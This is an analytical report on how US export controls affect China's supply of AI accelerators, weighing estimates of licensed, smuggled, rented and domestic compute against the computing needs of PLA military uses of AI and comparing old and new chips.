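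At $25,000 to $30,000 a chip, $2.4 billion buys 80,000 to 96,000 H200s. That is consistent with a Reuters report that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. But Reuters also reported that around 600,000 H200s were being held in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. At the same prices, those chips would be worth $15 billion to $18 billion, so Nvidia can't have counted most of them in that quarter's sales. Either Nvidia counted them in other quarters, or it has not booked them as sales to China, or the 600,000 figure is too high.

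If the true figure is at least half that number, the Chinese government turned away more compute in 2026 than Huawei was likely to make that year. In that case, American controls would not explain all of China's shortage. The refusal would also weaken the argument that selling chips keeps China dependent on American technology, because Beijing could see the risk of dependence too.

### Smuggled chips

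Smuggling has probably been a larger source of advanced chips for China than licensed H200 sales. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It estimates that about 159,000 of these arrived in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025, when smugglers handled more of Nvidia's newest chips.

The researchers combined two estimates. One started from criminal cases and press investigations of chips that left the legal supply chain, which together covered about 282,000 H100-equivalents. They lowered this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raised it to account for undetected cases. They thought investigators had probably detected about a quarter of the trade, but allowed for anything from 10 to 80 percent. The median of this estimate was about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

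The other estimate is based on the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal. It multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each might sell in a year, which gives a median of about 700,000. Journalists had found more than 70 dealers in 2024, most of them small, but the range for a single dealer ran from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, so the total can depend heavily on a few large dealers.

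Two cases account for about 252,000 of the 282,000 documented H100-equivalents. One is a US prosecution of a server maker's employees, which the courts have not yet decided. In the other, journalists compared the number of chips a Singapore-based cloud company had imported with the number Nvidia could find in the company's data centres. The missing chips may have gone somewhere other than China.

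Earlier estimates of smuggling are similar. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) gave a median of about 140,000 chips for 2024, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk later estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together. But ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI reused parts of the CNAS model of the Chinese market, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three separate counts would be. It seems well established that hundreds of thousands of chips were smuggled, but it is unclear whether the true figure is 300,000 or 1.5 million.

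### Compute rented abroad

American cloud providers may be China's largest source of compute and the least well measured. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated in May that Chinese customers could be renting between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. King wrote that even a modest share of American cloud capacity could be adding more than 60 percent to China's compute.

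The upper figure of nine million H100-equivalents is best read as a limit. Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents was about 3 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so the world total was about 22 million H100-equivalents. Nine million would be about two-fifths of that, and Chinese AI companies would be unlikely to complain of shortages if they had that much.

The new remote-access rule may cut off much of this rented supply. However, Carnegie Endowment (2026) warned in May, about a bill with the same purpose, that such controls would depend on technically robust enforcement and on settling what counts as exporting a service. A Chinese developer of shopping software can send its data to a server in Malaysia, but a weapons laboratory would be foolish to do so, which makes rented compute less useful to the PLA.

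### Adding it up

| Source | H100-equivalents | Period | Estimate by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Huawei's production | 155,000 to 400,000 | During 2026 | Feith, converted from B300s |
| Licensed Hopper chips | 80,000 to 96,000 | Quarter ended 25 October 2026 | Calculated from Nvidia's sales |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) | Total to the end of 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Rented abroad | 670,000 to 9 million | May 2026 | King |

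The table leaves out the chips that China had made or legally imported by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's documented smuggling cases equal roughly a quarter of that amount, so that amount must be about 1.2 million. Adding the median estimate of smuggled chips brings the total that Chinese companies owned to nearly 1.9 million. Adding King's lowest figure for rentals brings it to about 2.5 million, and adding Huawei's 2026 production and one quarter of licensed sales brings it to between 2.8 and 3.0 million. This still omits chips from other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon, and any chips smuggled in during 2026.

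ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up supply and arrived at about 2.8 million chips. In a second ChinaTalk article of the same name, Nick Corvino estimated how many chips China would need to train and run its models, and also got about 2.8 million. The two analysts compared notes only after finishing.

The match is weaker evidence than it looks because it depends on an assumption about how much Chinese companies use their chips. Corvino found a minimum need of about 558,000 H100-equivalents and assumed that companies keep only 20 percent of their fleet busy, which raises the total to 2.79 million (558,000 / 0.2). At 30 percent, the total would be 1.9 million, and at 10 percent it would be 5.6 million. ChinaTalk claimed only that the figure was right to within an order of magnitude.

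One way to guess how much computing power China would have had without the controls is to assume it kept the 20 to 25 percent share of Nvidia's sales that it had before October 2023. That share of the world's 22 million H100-equivalents would be 4.4 to 5.5 million. China owned about 1.9 million, or 35 to 43 percent of that amount. Including the 670,000 it rented, it could use 46 to 57 percent.

But American companies have raised their spending on data centres enormously since 2023, and Chinese companies might not have kept up even with free access to chips. If their share had fallen to 15 percent, they would have owned 3.3 million, and the cut would be closer to two-fifths. At 10 percent, there would be almost no cut. That is hard to believe, because Chinese companies keep saying that they want more chips. Feith reports that leaders of Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have called limited access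 to chips a major constraint. In December the founder of the Chinese AI company MiniMax gave his new model, M4, 50 points out of 100 and blamed limited computing power (Chi and Xu, 2026, *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*, in the state-owned Global Times). He may have wanted an excuse, but his explanation is consistent with the numbers.

China's gap with the United States in AI computing power is larger than the amount the controls cut from China's supply. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, and that their share had been falling. Each of the top American cloud companies owned more than all Chinese companies combined.

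The *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), published on 18 November, describes the gap in compute as "substantial, largely due to U.S. export controls" (quoted in Stan (2026), *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips*). The commission found that China trailed in advanced chipmaking, memory, chip tools and CUDA, the Nvidia software on which most AI developers rely.

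China's shortfall in advanced AI chips is clearly substantial. The controls plausibly caused most of it from late 2023 to 2025, when Washington kept Nvidia's best chips out of China and Chinese companies were eager to buy them. That is more doubtful for 2026, when Beijing held up hundreds of thousands of H200s that Washington had been willing to license.

Tighter enforcement could still widen the gap considerably. *Recursive Self-Denial*, by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China's economy, compared the compute installed in the United States with everything available to Chinese firms, including rented chips. If Washington enforced the new rental rule, stopped smuggling and withdrew the H200 licences, the American lead in 2027 would be twelvefold instead of sixfold. Assuming the American total stayed the same, this means about half the compute that Chinese firms would otherwise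 have that year depends on channels that Washington could, at least on paper, close.

In the same scenario, China's own chip production matters more by 2030. The American lead grows to seventeenfold if China's chip factories expand slowly and shrinks to fivefold if they do well. If a softer American policy let Chinese firms rent from large American cloud companies, the lead would be three- to fivefold.

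### Equipment controls and chip controls

Chris Miller, the historian who wrote *Chip War*, distinguishes the effects of controls on chipmaking equipment from those of controls on chips. People who ask whether "the controls" worked often treat the two as one, although they affect different companies at different speeds.

Equipment controls limit which chips China can make, while chip controls limit which ones Chinese companies can buy. Equipment controls act slowly, because a machine that SMIC bought in 2021 still works in 2026, but they last, because developing a replacement for ASML's EUV machine takes decades. Their effect is visible in SMIC's 7 nm-class process and Huawei's small share of world output. Chip controls act within months but are easier to evade, because a server is much easier to smuggle than a bus-sized lithography machine that needs the manufacturer's engineers to keep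 it running.

Controls on chips and controls on chipmaking machines also have opposite effects on Chinese industry. US bans on Nvidia's chips give Huawei customers who would never have considered its Ascend chips, while bans on lithography machines keep it from making enough chips to supply them all. Banning the chips while selling the machines would therefore do a lot to help China build its own accelerators, and the United States and its allies came close to doing that until the controls on machines caught up.

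### Did the controls speed up China's self-reliance?

Critics say the controls pushed China to develop its own technology. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* argues that they gained time but also created a separate Chinese technology industry, beyond Western influence. In 2025, Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, similarly argued that the controls were driving China to replace American suppliers, who would lose the sales that pay for their research.

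There is plenty of evidence that Chinese companies now buy more Chinese chips. Analysts expect Nvidia and AMD to lose nearly all of China's AI accelerator market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has said he leads a network of more than 2,000 companies working to make China's whole chip industry over 70 percent self-sufficient by 2028.

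Gregory Allen, also writing at CSIS, has replied that China chose self-reliance before Washington gave it any reason to. GAO recorded self-sufficiency in chips as official Chinese policy in 2002, and the government set up a national chip investment fund in 2014. In 2015, the Made in China 2025 plan came with a goal of 70 percent self-sufficiency in chips by 2025. Ren's target is the same goal with a later date, although he may be measuring something slightly different. Huawei announced its first Ascend accelerators in October 2018, four years before the rule that is said to have made them necessary.

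Allen is right about the government, whose officials had wanted Chinese chips for decades. But Chinese companies kept buying better foreign ones until April 2018, when the United States cut off ZTE, a Chinese maker of telephone equipment, from American parts. ZTE had to stop most of its business within weeks, and any Chinese manager could then see the point of a second supplier. The controls did not create the government's policy, but they probably made it much easier to carry out.

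A bigger Chinese chip industry doesn't by itself mean that the controls failed. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that they are really aimed at advanced AI, for which the total amount of compute matters. By that standard, China could buy nine-tenths of its accelerators from domestic makers and still be worse off if its total supply were much smaller than it would have been with Nvidia in the market. If Chinese production eventually exceeded what China would have imported, the critics of the controls would be right. If Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei is correct, that won't happen this decade.

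To separate the effect of the controls from that of Chinese policy, economists need companies that faced the same policy but different controls. Suppose that factories under US restrictions raised the Chinese share of their equipment purchases from 10 to 30 percent, while similar unrestricted factories went from 10 to 20 percent. The first group rose by 20 points and the second by 10, so the controls would account for the other 10:

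effect of the controls = (30 − 10) − (20 − 10) = 10 percentage points

These numbers are invented, and real ones would be hard to interpret. An unrestricted factory may switch suppliers in case it is restricted next, which would make the controls' effect look smaller than it was. The Chinese government also gives the most money to the companies that the US restricts, which would make the effect look larger.

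The best-known study of individual firms looks mainly at American companies. Matteo Crosignani of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and three co-authors found in 2024 that US suppliers hit by export controls became more likely to drop Chinese customers, including customers that the controls did not cover. The suppliers lost about $130 billion in stock-market value. This supports the critics' point about the cost to American companies, and it shows that the controls cut more ties than they required. The study doesn't show whether the dropped customers found equally good Chinese suppliers, or whether they would have switched to Chinese suppliers anyway.

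China has expanded quickly in mature-node chips, which the controls mostly left alone, so industrial policy can evidently produce growth without a ban. The Chinese memory company CXMT had developed HBM samples by May 2024, seven months before Washington restricted HBM sales. If CXMT's investment in HBM jumped after December 2024 while its investment in ordinary memory did not, that would be good evidence for the critics. Purchasing records from Chinese chip factories would be better evidence, but few are public.

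## Which military uses of AI need the newest chips?

Most military uses of AI don't need more chips, or newer ones, than the PLA can get, so a chip shortage doesn't hurt them. Recognising a target takes one small chip, and translating large volumes of documents takes a few dozen older-generation accelerators. Training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) takes thousands of recent accelerators for weeks or months, but Chinese companies do this and the PLA can then use their models. The controls therefore affect military AI mainly by making the PLA's models somewhat worse and possibly by limiting how many copies of them it can run.

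### What intelligentised warfare asks of computers

In *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, Mayer (2025) traces the PLA's doctrine on "intelligentized" warfare to *Science of Military Strategy 2020*, a book from China's National Defense University that treats AI, autonomy and big data as essential to future conflict. Chinese leaders describe this kind of warfare as a third stage of modernisation. According to *China's Military AI Wish List*, by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the PLA first added machinery, then networks and data, and now wants AI to make sense of the data. In a war, the PLA would try to find the sensors, communication links and command posts that let an enemy's forces work together, and strike those first.

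American doctrine divides a strike into six steps: find the target, fix its position, track it, choose a weapon and a time, attack, and assess the damage. Most of the PLA targeting projects that Probasco and colleagues read about concern the first three steps. In these steps, a computer repeats a modest calculation on a continuous stream of images, radar echoes, radio signals and underwater sounds. The total computation grows with the number of sensors, and a more sophisticated model doesn't always help much.

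Language models can help commanders decide what to do. Many armed forces want such software, but the PLA has an extra reason, because Chinese strategists distrust its inexperienced officers. Takshashila Institution's *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?* (2026) warns that PLA writers often treat AI as a shortcut around the lack of combat experience. This may hide weaknesses in training, cooperation between the services and campaign design, which chips cannot fix.

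### An image detector and a frontier model

Suppose a PLA unit has software that recognises everyday objects in pictures and wants it to recognise American destroyers. The unit can fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on labelled pictures of ships. One server with eight A100s, running for a day, should be plenty. Each A100 performs up to 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, a well-run job achieves perhaps 40 percent of that, and a day has 86,400 seconds:

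8 × 312 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 8.6 × 10^19 operations

For a language model, the usual estimate is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of words it reads. Reading one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

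6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

That is about 38,000 times as much as the ship detector needs. The unit's eight A100s would take 104 years.

DeepSeek's technical report provides a check on the larger number, because it lists 2.66 million chip-hours for the main training run on Nvidia H800s, the China version of the H100. Dividing the operations by the chip-hours gives about 343 trillion operations a second for each chip, or 35 percent of the H800's peak speed on 16-bit numbers. The real utilisation was below 35 percent, because DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is twice as high, but the figure is believable.

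The estimate for the detector is less certain, because chips training a small image model often sit idle while data loads and may not reach 40 percent utilization, and many fine-tuning jobs finish within hours. The estimate for DeepSeek-V3 also leaves out the experiments before the final run. Correcting for any of these would widen the gap between the two estimates.

The gap shrinks over time if the goal stays the same. Kyle Dotterrer, a US Army captain and research scientist, wrote for West Point's Modern War Institute that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls to about a third each year. At that rate, matching DeepSeek-V3 two years after its release would take a ninth of the original compute, which a thousand A100s could supply in about five weeks. But the frontier has also advanced, and by 2025 the largest training clusters had hundreds of thousands of chips.

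### Military tasks sorted by compute

The table gives rough orders of magnitude for a single user or unit. Training happens once for each version of a model, while inference happens every time someone uses it.

| Task | Training | Inference | Where the inference chips sit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target recognition on a drone | One server, hours or days | One chip of a few watts to 60 watts | On the drone |
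| Satellite images | One or a few servers, days | One server to thousands of accelerators | Data centre, with small filters in orbit |
| Translation and documents | None, if a civilian model will do | One server to a few dozen accelerators | Headquarters or data centre |
| Planning and command support | Fine-tuning of a civilian model | A few servers to hundreds of accelerators | Headquarters, ships, command vehicles |
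| Drone-swarm control | Simulation on a few servers, days or weeks | Small processors | On the drones and at a control station |
| Cyber operations | A frontier model | One server to thousands of accelerators | Data centre |
| Frontier model | Thousands of recent accelerators or far more, weeks or months | Depends on the number of users | Large civilian data centres |

Power is the tightest limit on a drone, so the main benefit of a newer chip is that it lets the drone run a larger model on the same battery.

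**Satellite images.** A small model can search an ocean for ships with fairly little computing power. One detector needs 9 billion operations to process a picture of 640 by 640 pixels, which covers 0.41 square kilometres if each pixel is a metre wide. The Pacific covers about 165 million square kilometres, or 400 million pictures. Searching all of them once an hour takes about 10^15 operations a second, which eight A100s can deliver at 40 percent utilisation. A model that needs a hundred times more computation per pixel, working on half-metre pixels, would need about 3,200 A100s.

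No country can photograph the whole Pacific at that resolution every hour, and clouds would hide much of it. Satellite coverage and weather are therefore likely to limit the PLA's search for American ships before a shortage of AI chips does. Combining radar, infrared and radio data in one model takes more computing power, but an analyst can greatly reduce the amount needed by running that model only where a lighter one has found something.

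**Translation and documents.** The PLA wants software that translates Ukrainian and English texts, summarises foreign policy papers and extracts speech from video, according to Probasco and colleagues. A 500-word page is about 700 tokens to read and another 700 to write. Inference skips the corrections that training makes, so it takes only two operations per parameter for each token. With DeepSeek-V3, one page costs

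2 × 37 × 10^9 × 1,400 ≈ 10^14 operations

Processing a million pages a day, the workload of a large intelligence office, would take ten A100s at 40 percent utilisation, or about forty at a more realistic 10 percent. Nvidia released the A100 in 2020, and forty of them fit in a few racks.

**Planning and command support.** According to Brandsit's *The paradox of the Chinese military*, researchers at Xi'an Technological University described a DeepSeek-based system that assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. They said a conventional planning team would need 48 hours. If a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 had written 500 tokens about each scenario, it would have needed between 60 and 250 A100s to finish in 48 seconds. The researchers probably had the language model set up the problem and an ordinary simulator run the scenarios, which would have been easier for a university laboratory.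 The speed doesn't show whether the plans were good.

Data may be a harder problem than chips for planning software. *Beyond Targeting*, by Igor Mikolic-Torreira and Emelia Probasco (CSET, July 2026), found that access to data was critical to getting full value from such systems. For example, a model can't help a commander assess the fuel supply without access to the fuel records.

**Drone-swarm control.** The PLA has requested a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Eighty aircraft make 3,160 pairs, so checking every pair for a collision ten times a second takes 31,600 checks a second, which a phone can do. Training the aircraft to cooperate takes more computing power. Developers often use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error in a simulator, but this can run on a few servers if the simulator is simple.

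A single A100 could even run the small detector on video from all 80 drones. But it is hard to get 80 video feeds through enemy jamming, so designers put recognition on the drones themselves. Dotterrer makes the same point about ships, aircraft and forward bases, where a link to a distant data centre may fail. The PLA would need many small, efficient chips to process data on site, and a surplus of H100s in Inner Mongolia would not help much.

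### The case that frontier compute matters

Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, told American lawmakers that Nvidia's advanced chips would "supercharge Beijing's military modernization", MeriTalk reported. He listed nuclear weapons, cyber warfare, autonomous drones, biological warfare and intelligence. These uses have very different computing needs. Supercomputers can simulate nuclear weapons without Nvidia accelerators, and an autonomous drone can't carry an Nvidia H100.

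In *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, an essay for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, Bresnick (2026) argues that combining sensor feeds, training and running language models, and supporting commanders' decisions require advanced chips, but concedes that computer vision often does not. He also concedes that stricter controls would not threaten all of China's military AI, but argues that the PLA may lack the hardware to deploy its AI tools as widely as it wants.

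How many chips the PLA needs for AI assistants depends mainly on how widely it uses them. Suppose 100,000 officers and analysts each have an assistant the size of DeepSeek-V3 that writes 50 tokens a second without pause. At 10 percent utilisation, that takes about 12,000 A100s, or roughly 4,000 H100-equivalents. Chinese companies owned nearly 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the PLA would need about 0.2 percent of the national supply, which a government that gives its army priority could find easily. A million assistants, each ten times as demanding, would need 400,000 H100-equivalents, or about a fifth of the supply, and the government would have to take chips from companies that already complain of shortages.

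Lennart Heim, who studies compute and AI policy, has made the argument about quantity most clearly, though he applies it to the whole economy. In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), he compares accelerators to production lines. A manufacturer with few lines can still build one excellent product but can't make it for everyone. A country with a tenth of its rival's compute can put enough into one training run to match the rival's model, but can deploy only about a tenth as many AI "employees". He suggested earlier, in ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, that the controls might matter in deployment sooner than in training. Newer models strengthen his case because they generate long chains of reasoning before they answer, which takes many more tokens per task.

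Gregory Allen of CSIS, who directed strategy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told a Senate subcommittee in December 2025 that compute was almost certainly the largest American advantage over China in AI. In his testimony, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, he argued that Chinese companies might well have built the first cluster of a million AI chips if there had been no controls. He quoted DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that Chinese companies needed two to four times the computing power to get the same results.

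This is good evidence that the controls hurt Chinese AI companies, but much weaker evidence that they hurt the PLA, because Allen said little about which military tasks need all that compute. Feith (2026) told senators in June that frontier AI increasingly benefits from scale, but also said little about which military tasks need that scale.

McFaul and Bresnick write in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that, as far as they know, commercial laboratories, not the government, develop China's most capable models. The PLA has asked for systems that use those models, including models from DeepSeek, which trained them on American-designed chips. If the controls slow the laboratories, the PLA will eventually get worse models than it otherwise would.

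That reasoning seems right, but the effect may be small. Dotterrer estimates that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best models overall by about three months. An army that relies on a model several months old loses very little when translating documents, but it loses more in a contest where both sides use AI against each other.

### The case that the PLA can do without them

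Harjani thought most existing military uses did not need chips below 10 nm. He made an exception for AI, where he expected China's lack of EUV machines to become a constraint as the PLA's demand grew. So he disagreed with Bresnick mostly about timing.

In October 2023, Zhou Chenming of the Yuan Wang think tank in Beijing said the PLA's active weapons ran mainly on 45 and 28 nm chips and did not need A100s or H100s, according to South China Morning Post's *New US export limits on AI chips won’t affect PLA immediately*. He accepted that the military also needed supercomputers and large language models, but said China had developed substitute chips for those. China did have substitutes, but far fewer than its companies want. Heim told the same newspaper that the controls would affect whatever was "computing intensive" in the military, such as training or deploying frontier models. Andrei Chang,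 another analyst in the article, expected no effect on the PLA's equipment for two or three years, a period that ended in October 2026.

Other sceptics also expect the effect to come later. Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment told Defense News in January 2023 that a war over Taiwan in the next five or ten years would depend on amphibious landings and political will, and that AI would not decide it. He added that China could do much of the same work by buying more chips that fall just below the legal threshold. Jennifer Kavanagh of Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours American military restraint, said the controls would not stop technologies due by 2027 and were probably aimed at those of 2035.

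Nvidia, which wants to sell to China, made the boldest claim when it told Tom's Hardware that China had more than enough domestic chips for all its military applications, "with millions to spare". It is plausible that China has enough for every use in the table except training frontier models and running them on a huge scale. But a surplus of millions is hard to reconcile with China's total stock of about 1.9 million H100-equivalents, which includes foreign chips.

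In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) raise a different objection, that the amount of compute is not a good guide to military danger. They point out that models built for one military purpose can beat general ones at that purpose. Israel's Gospel and Lavender systems, which helped choose targets in Gaza, were not large general-purpose models (foundation models). They argue that the data a targeting system learns from, especially personal data about the people it tracks, matters more than the hardware.

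They were writing about a US rule, since revoked, that required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. DeepSeek-V3 used about 3 percent of that and is good enough for much of the PLA's office work, which supports their point about thresholds. But they go too far in calling the link between compute and ability false. For general-purpose models, more compute has usually brought more ability, and the added ability seems to matter in cyber operations.

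### Maven in the Iran war

In 2017, three years before Nvidia released the A100, the Pentagon began Project Maven to recognise objects in drone video. It has since grown into the Maven Smart System, a targeting and command platform from the software company Palantir. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026.

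In April, a commentary in the PLA's newspaper, PLA Daily, said the Iran war was the first in which AI was used throughout the whole cycle of operations, from intelligence analysis to damage assessment, Liu reported in *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military*. The newspaper concluded that this had demonstrated AI's strategic value, and urged the PLA to adopt AI faster.

How much of the campaign depended on AI is disputed. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to Newsweek, press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Outlook India, September 2026).

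Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude, a general-purpose AI model, at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June 2026 that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in that strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, June 2026). Nobody has published a comparison with what the same planners could have done without AI. The United States also had the aircraft, missiles and intelligence for a very large opening attack, so the number of targets is poor evidence of what the software added.

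The computing behind such a campaign could be surprisingly modest. Suppose a language model reads and writes 100,000 tokens for each target, about 150 pages. For 1,000 targets and a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, that comes to

1,000 × 100,000 × 2 × 37 × 10^9 ≈ 7.4 × 10^18 operations

Three A100s could do this in a day at 10 percent utilisation. If the model were ten times as demanding, thirty would be enough. Image recognition would need more computing power on top of that, but with a small model it could run on a few servers, as the search for ships could.

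A Chinese version of Maven would therefore need a capable model but relatively few chips. It would be harder to acquire the satellites that collect the images, the networks that combine data from different military services, and the staff who check whether records of a building's use are still correct. If the press reports about Minab are right, using a system to pick targets quickly from old data mostly causes an army to make mistakes faster.

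### Cyber operations and access to the best models

Model quality seems to matter more in cyber operations than in any other military task, and the US government's treatment of Anthropic provides some evidence of this. In mid-July 2026 the Air Force ordered contractors to remove the company's products from weapons and control software by 1 September, then suspended the order within a month, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). The dispute was over restrictions Anthropic had tried to place on military use of its models.

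The National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic espionage, had been allowed to keep using Anthropic's models. Senior NSA officials argued that without one of them, Mythos, it would be much harder to find and fix vulnerabilities in the Pentagon's own systems. Current and former officials said that critical tests were also under way to see whether Mythos could break into well-protected foreign networks. The agency wanted the model even during a public feud with its maker, which suggests that the alternatives were worse. However, the officials had an interest in keeping their tool, and the test results are not public.

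A small difference in model quality can matter a great deal because an intrusion has many steps. If an intrusion takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right 95 percent of the time, it succeeds in 36 percent of attempts. At 99 percent per step, it succeeds in 82 percent.

More computing can sometimes make up for a weaker model. With four independent attempts, the weaker model succeeds at least once in 83 percent of cases, so it matches the stronger model with four times the computing. This works when an attacker is searching for flaws in a copy of some software on its own computers, where failed attempts have no consequences, but works badly inside a live network, where they may alert the defenders. The PLA could therefore use many older accelerators to look for flaws, but would want the best model it could get for the break-in itself.

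Some cyber work needs no AI. Tom's Hardware reported that a PLA cybersecurity unit sought servers with A100s to run hashcat, a password-cracking program. Hashcat tries huge numbers of guesses, so doubling the number of chips halves the time it takes, without needing a newer chip.

Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, appeared at the same Senate hearing as Allen. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) named military cyber operations among the uses of frontier models and called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor that could let China catch up. Anthropic would benefit from controls that hold back its Chinese competitors, so his view needs support from elsewhere, and the NSA's reliance on Mythos provides some.

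A foreign military with an account can use an American model without having accelerators of its own. Washington has begun to treat this as a separate problem, and in 2026 it restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models, according to American Action Forum. Chinese developers can also train a model on the answers of a better one, a technique called distillation. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) argues that rivals don't need to break into the Pentagon's systems, because they can distill the publicly released models those systems are built on. Distillation avoids much of the compute needed to train the original model. It works less well for a model like Mythos that few people can query, and the copy always comes later than the original.

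In cyber operations, even a few months' delay can be a serious disadvantage. A defender with the stronger model can find flaws first and repair them before a rival has a model good enough to find them. The defender loses this advantage if software owners don't install the repairs, and the Pentagon still has many old systems to patch.

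## Can older AI accelerators do the work of new ones?

Older accelerators can run almost any calculation that newer ones can, if there are enough of them. In training, about three A100s can replace one H100, and about thirteen can replace one Rubin, Nvidia's newest chip. Using more chips for the same work takes more electricity, causes more breakdowns and means more time spent passing data between chips. The gap between older and newer chips is smaller when running trained models, because that work depends heavily on memory, which has improved more slowly than arithmetic.

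### Speed, memory and links

The computing speeds below are peaks for 16-bit numbers, the usual format for training in recent years. Link speeds count traffic in both directions. The figures for Rubin come from NVIDIA, and most of those for Huawei's Ascend chips come from Epoch AI.

| Chip | Year | Speed (trillion operations a second) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB a second) | Links (TB a second) |
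| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V100 | 2017 | 125 | 32 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| A100 | 2020 | 312 | 80 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| H100 | 2022 | 989 | 80 | 3.35 | 0.9 |
| H20 | 2024 | 148 | 96 | 4.0 | 0.9 |
| H200 | 2024 | 989 | 141 | 4.8 | 0.9 |
| Ascend 910C | 2025 | 780 | 128 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| B300 (Blackwell) | 2025 | 2,250 | 270 | 8.0 | 1.8 |
| Ascend 950DT | 2026 | 547 | 144 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 4,000 | 288 | 19.2 | 3.0 |

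Accelerators' power draw has risen more slowly than their speed. The maximum is 300 watts for a V100, 400 for an A100 or H20, 700 for an H100 or H200, and 1,100 for a B300. Huawei's Atlas 350, a card with a cut-down Ascend 950, performs 425 trillion 16-bit operations a second and draws up to 600 watts, so it is about as efficient as an A100.

Huawei advertises that card as 2.87 times as fast as an H20. It was probably comparing the two chips' 16-bit speeds, which give this ratio (425 / 148 = 2.87). Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* called the figure impossible to verify because the H20 has no circuits for the 4-bit numbers that Huawei emphasised.

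Huawei's newest chip, the 950, is slower on 16-bit numbers than the 910C that came before it. The 950 has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, while the 910C has two of about 665, probably because smaller dies are less likely to contain a defect, according to Epoch AI. The 950 is better with shorter numbers. Huawei says it performs 1,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers and 2,000 trillion on 4-bit ones. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, performs about 1,980 trillion on 8-bit numbers, about twice the speed of Huawei's 2026 chip.

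Experts disagree about how far Huawei's chips trail Nvidia's H200. One recent study of Nvidia's chips calls the H200 "marginally more powerful" than Huawei's 910C. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calls the H200 far better for training than any other chip available in China. By its specifications, the 910C has 79 percent of the H200's speed and two-thirds of its memory bandwidth, which is already more than a marginal difference. DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C performed only 60 percent as well as an H100 even on inference, which is easier for Chinese chips than training.

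### How fast old chips fall behind

That study, by Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, covers 102 Nvidia data-centre chips released between 2007 and 2025. Their 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took 3.3 to 3.4 years to double. Over four years, that gives

speed: 2^(4 / 1.43) ≈ 7 times

memory bandwidth: 2^(4 / 3.4) ≈ 2.3 times

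A four-year-old chip therefore has about a seventh of a new one's speed but more than two-fifths of its memory bandwidth. Much of the gain in speed came from tensor cores, which Nvidia introduced in 2017 as circuits for multiplying tables of numbers. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that speed will keep rising this fast.

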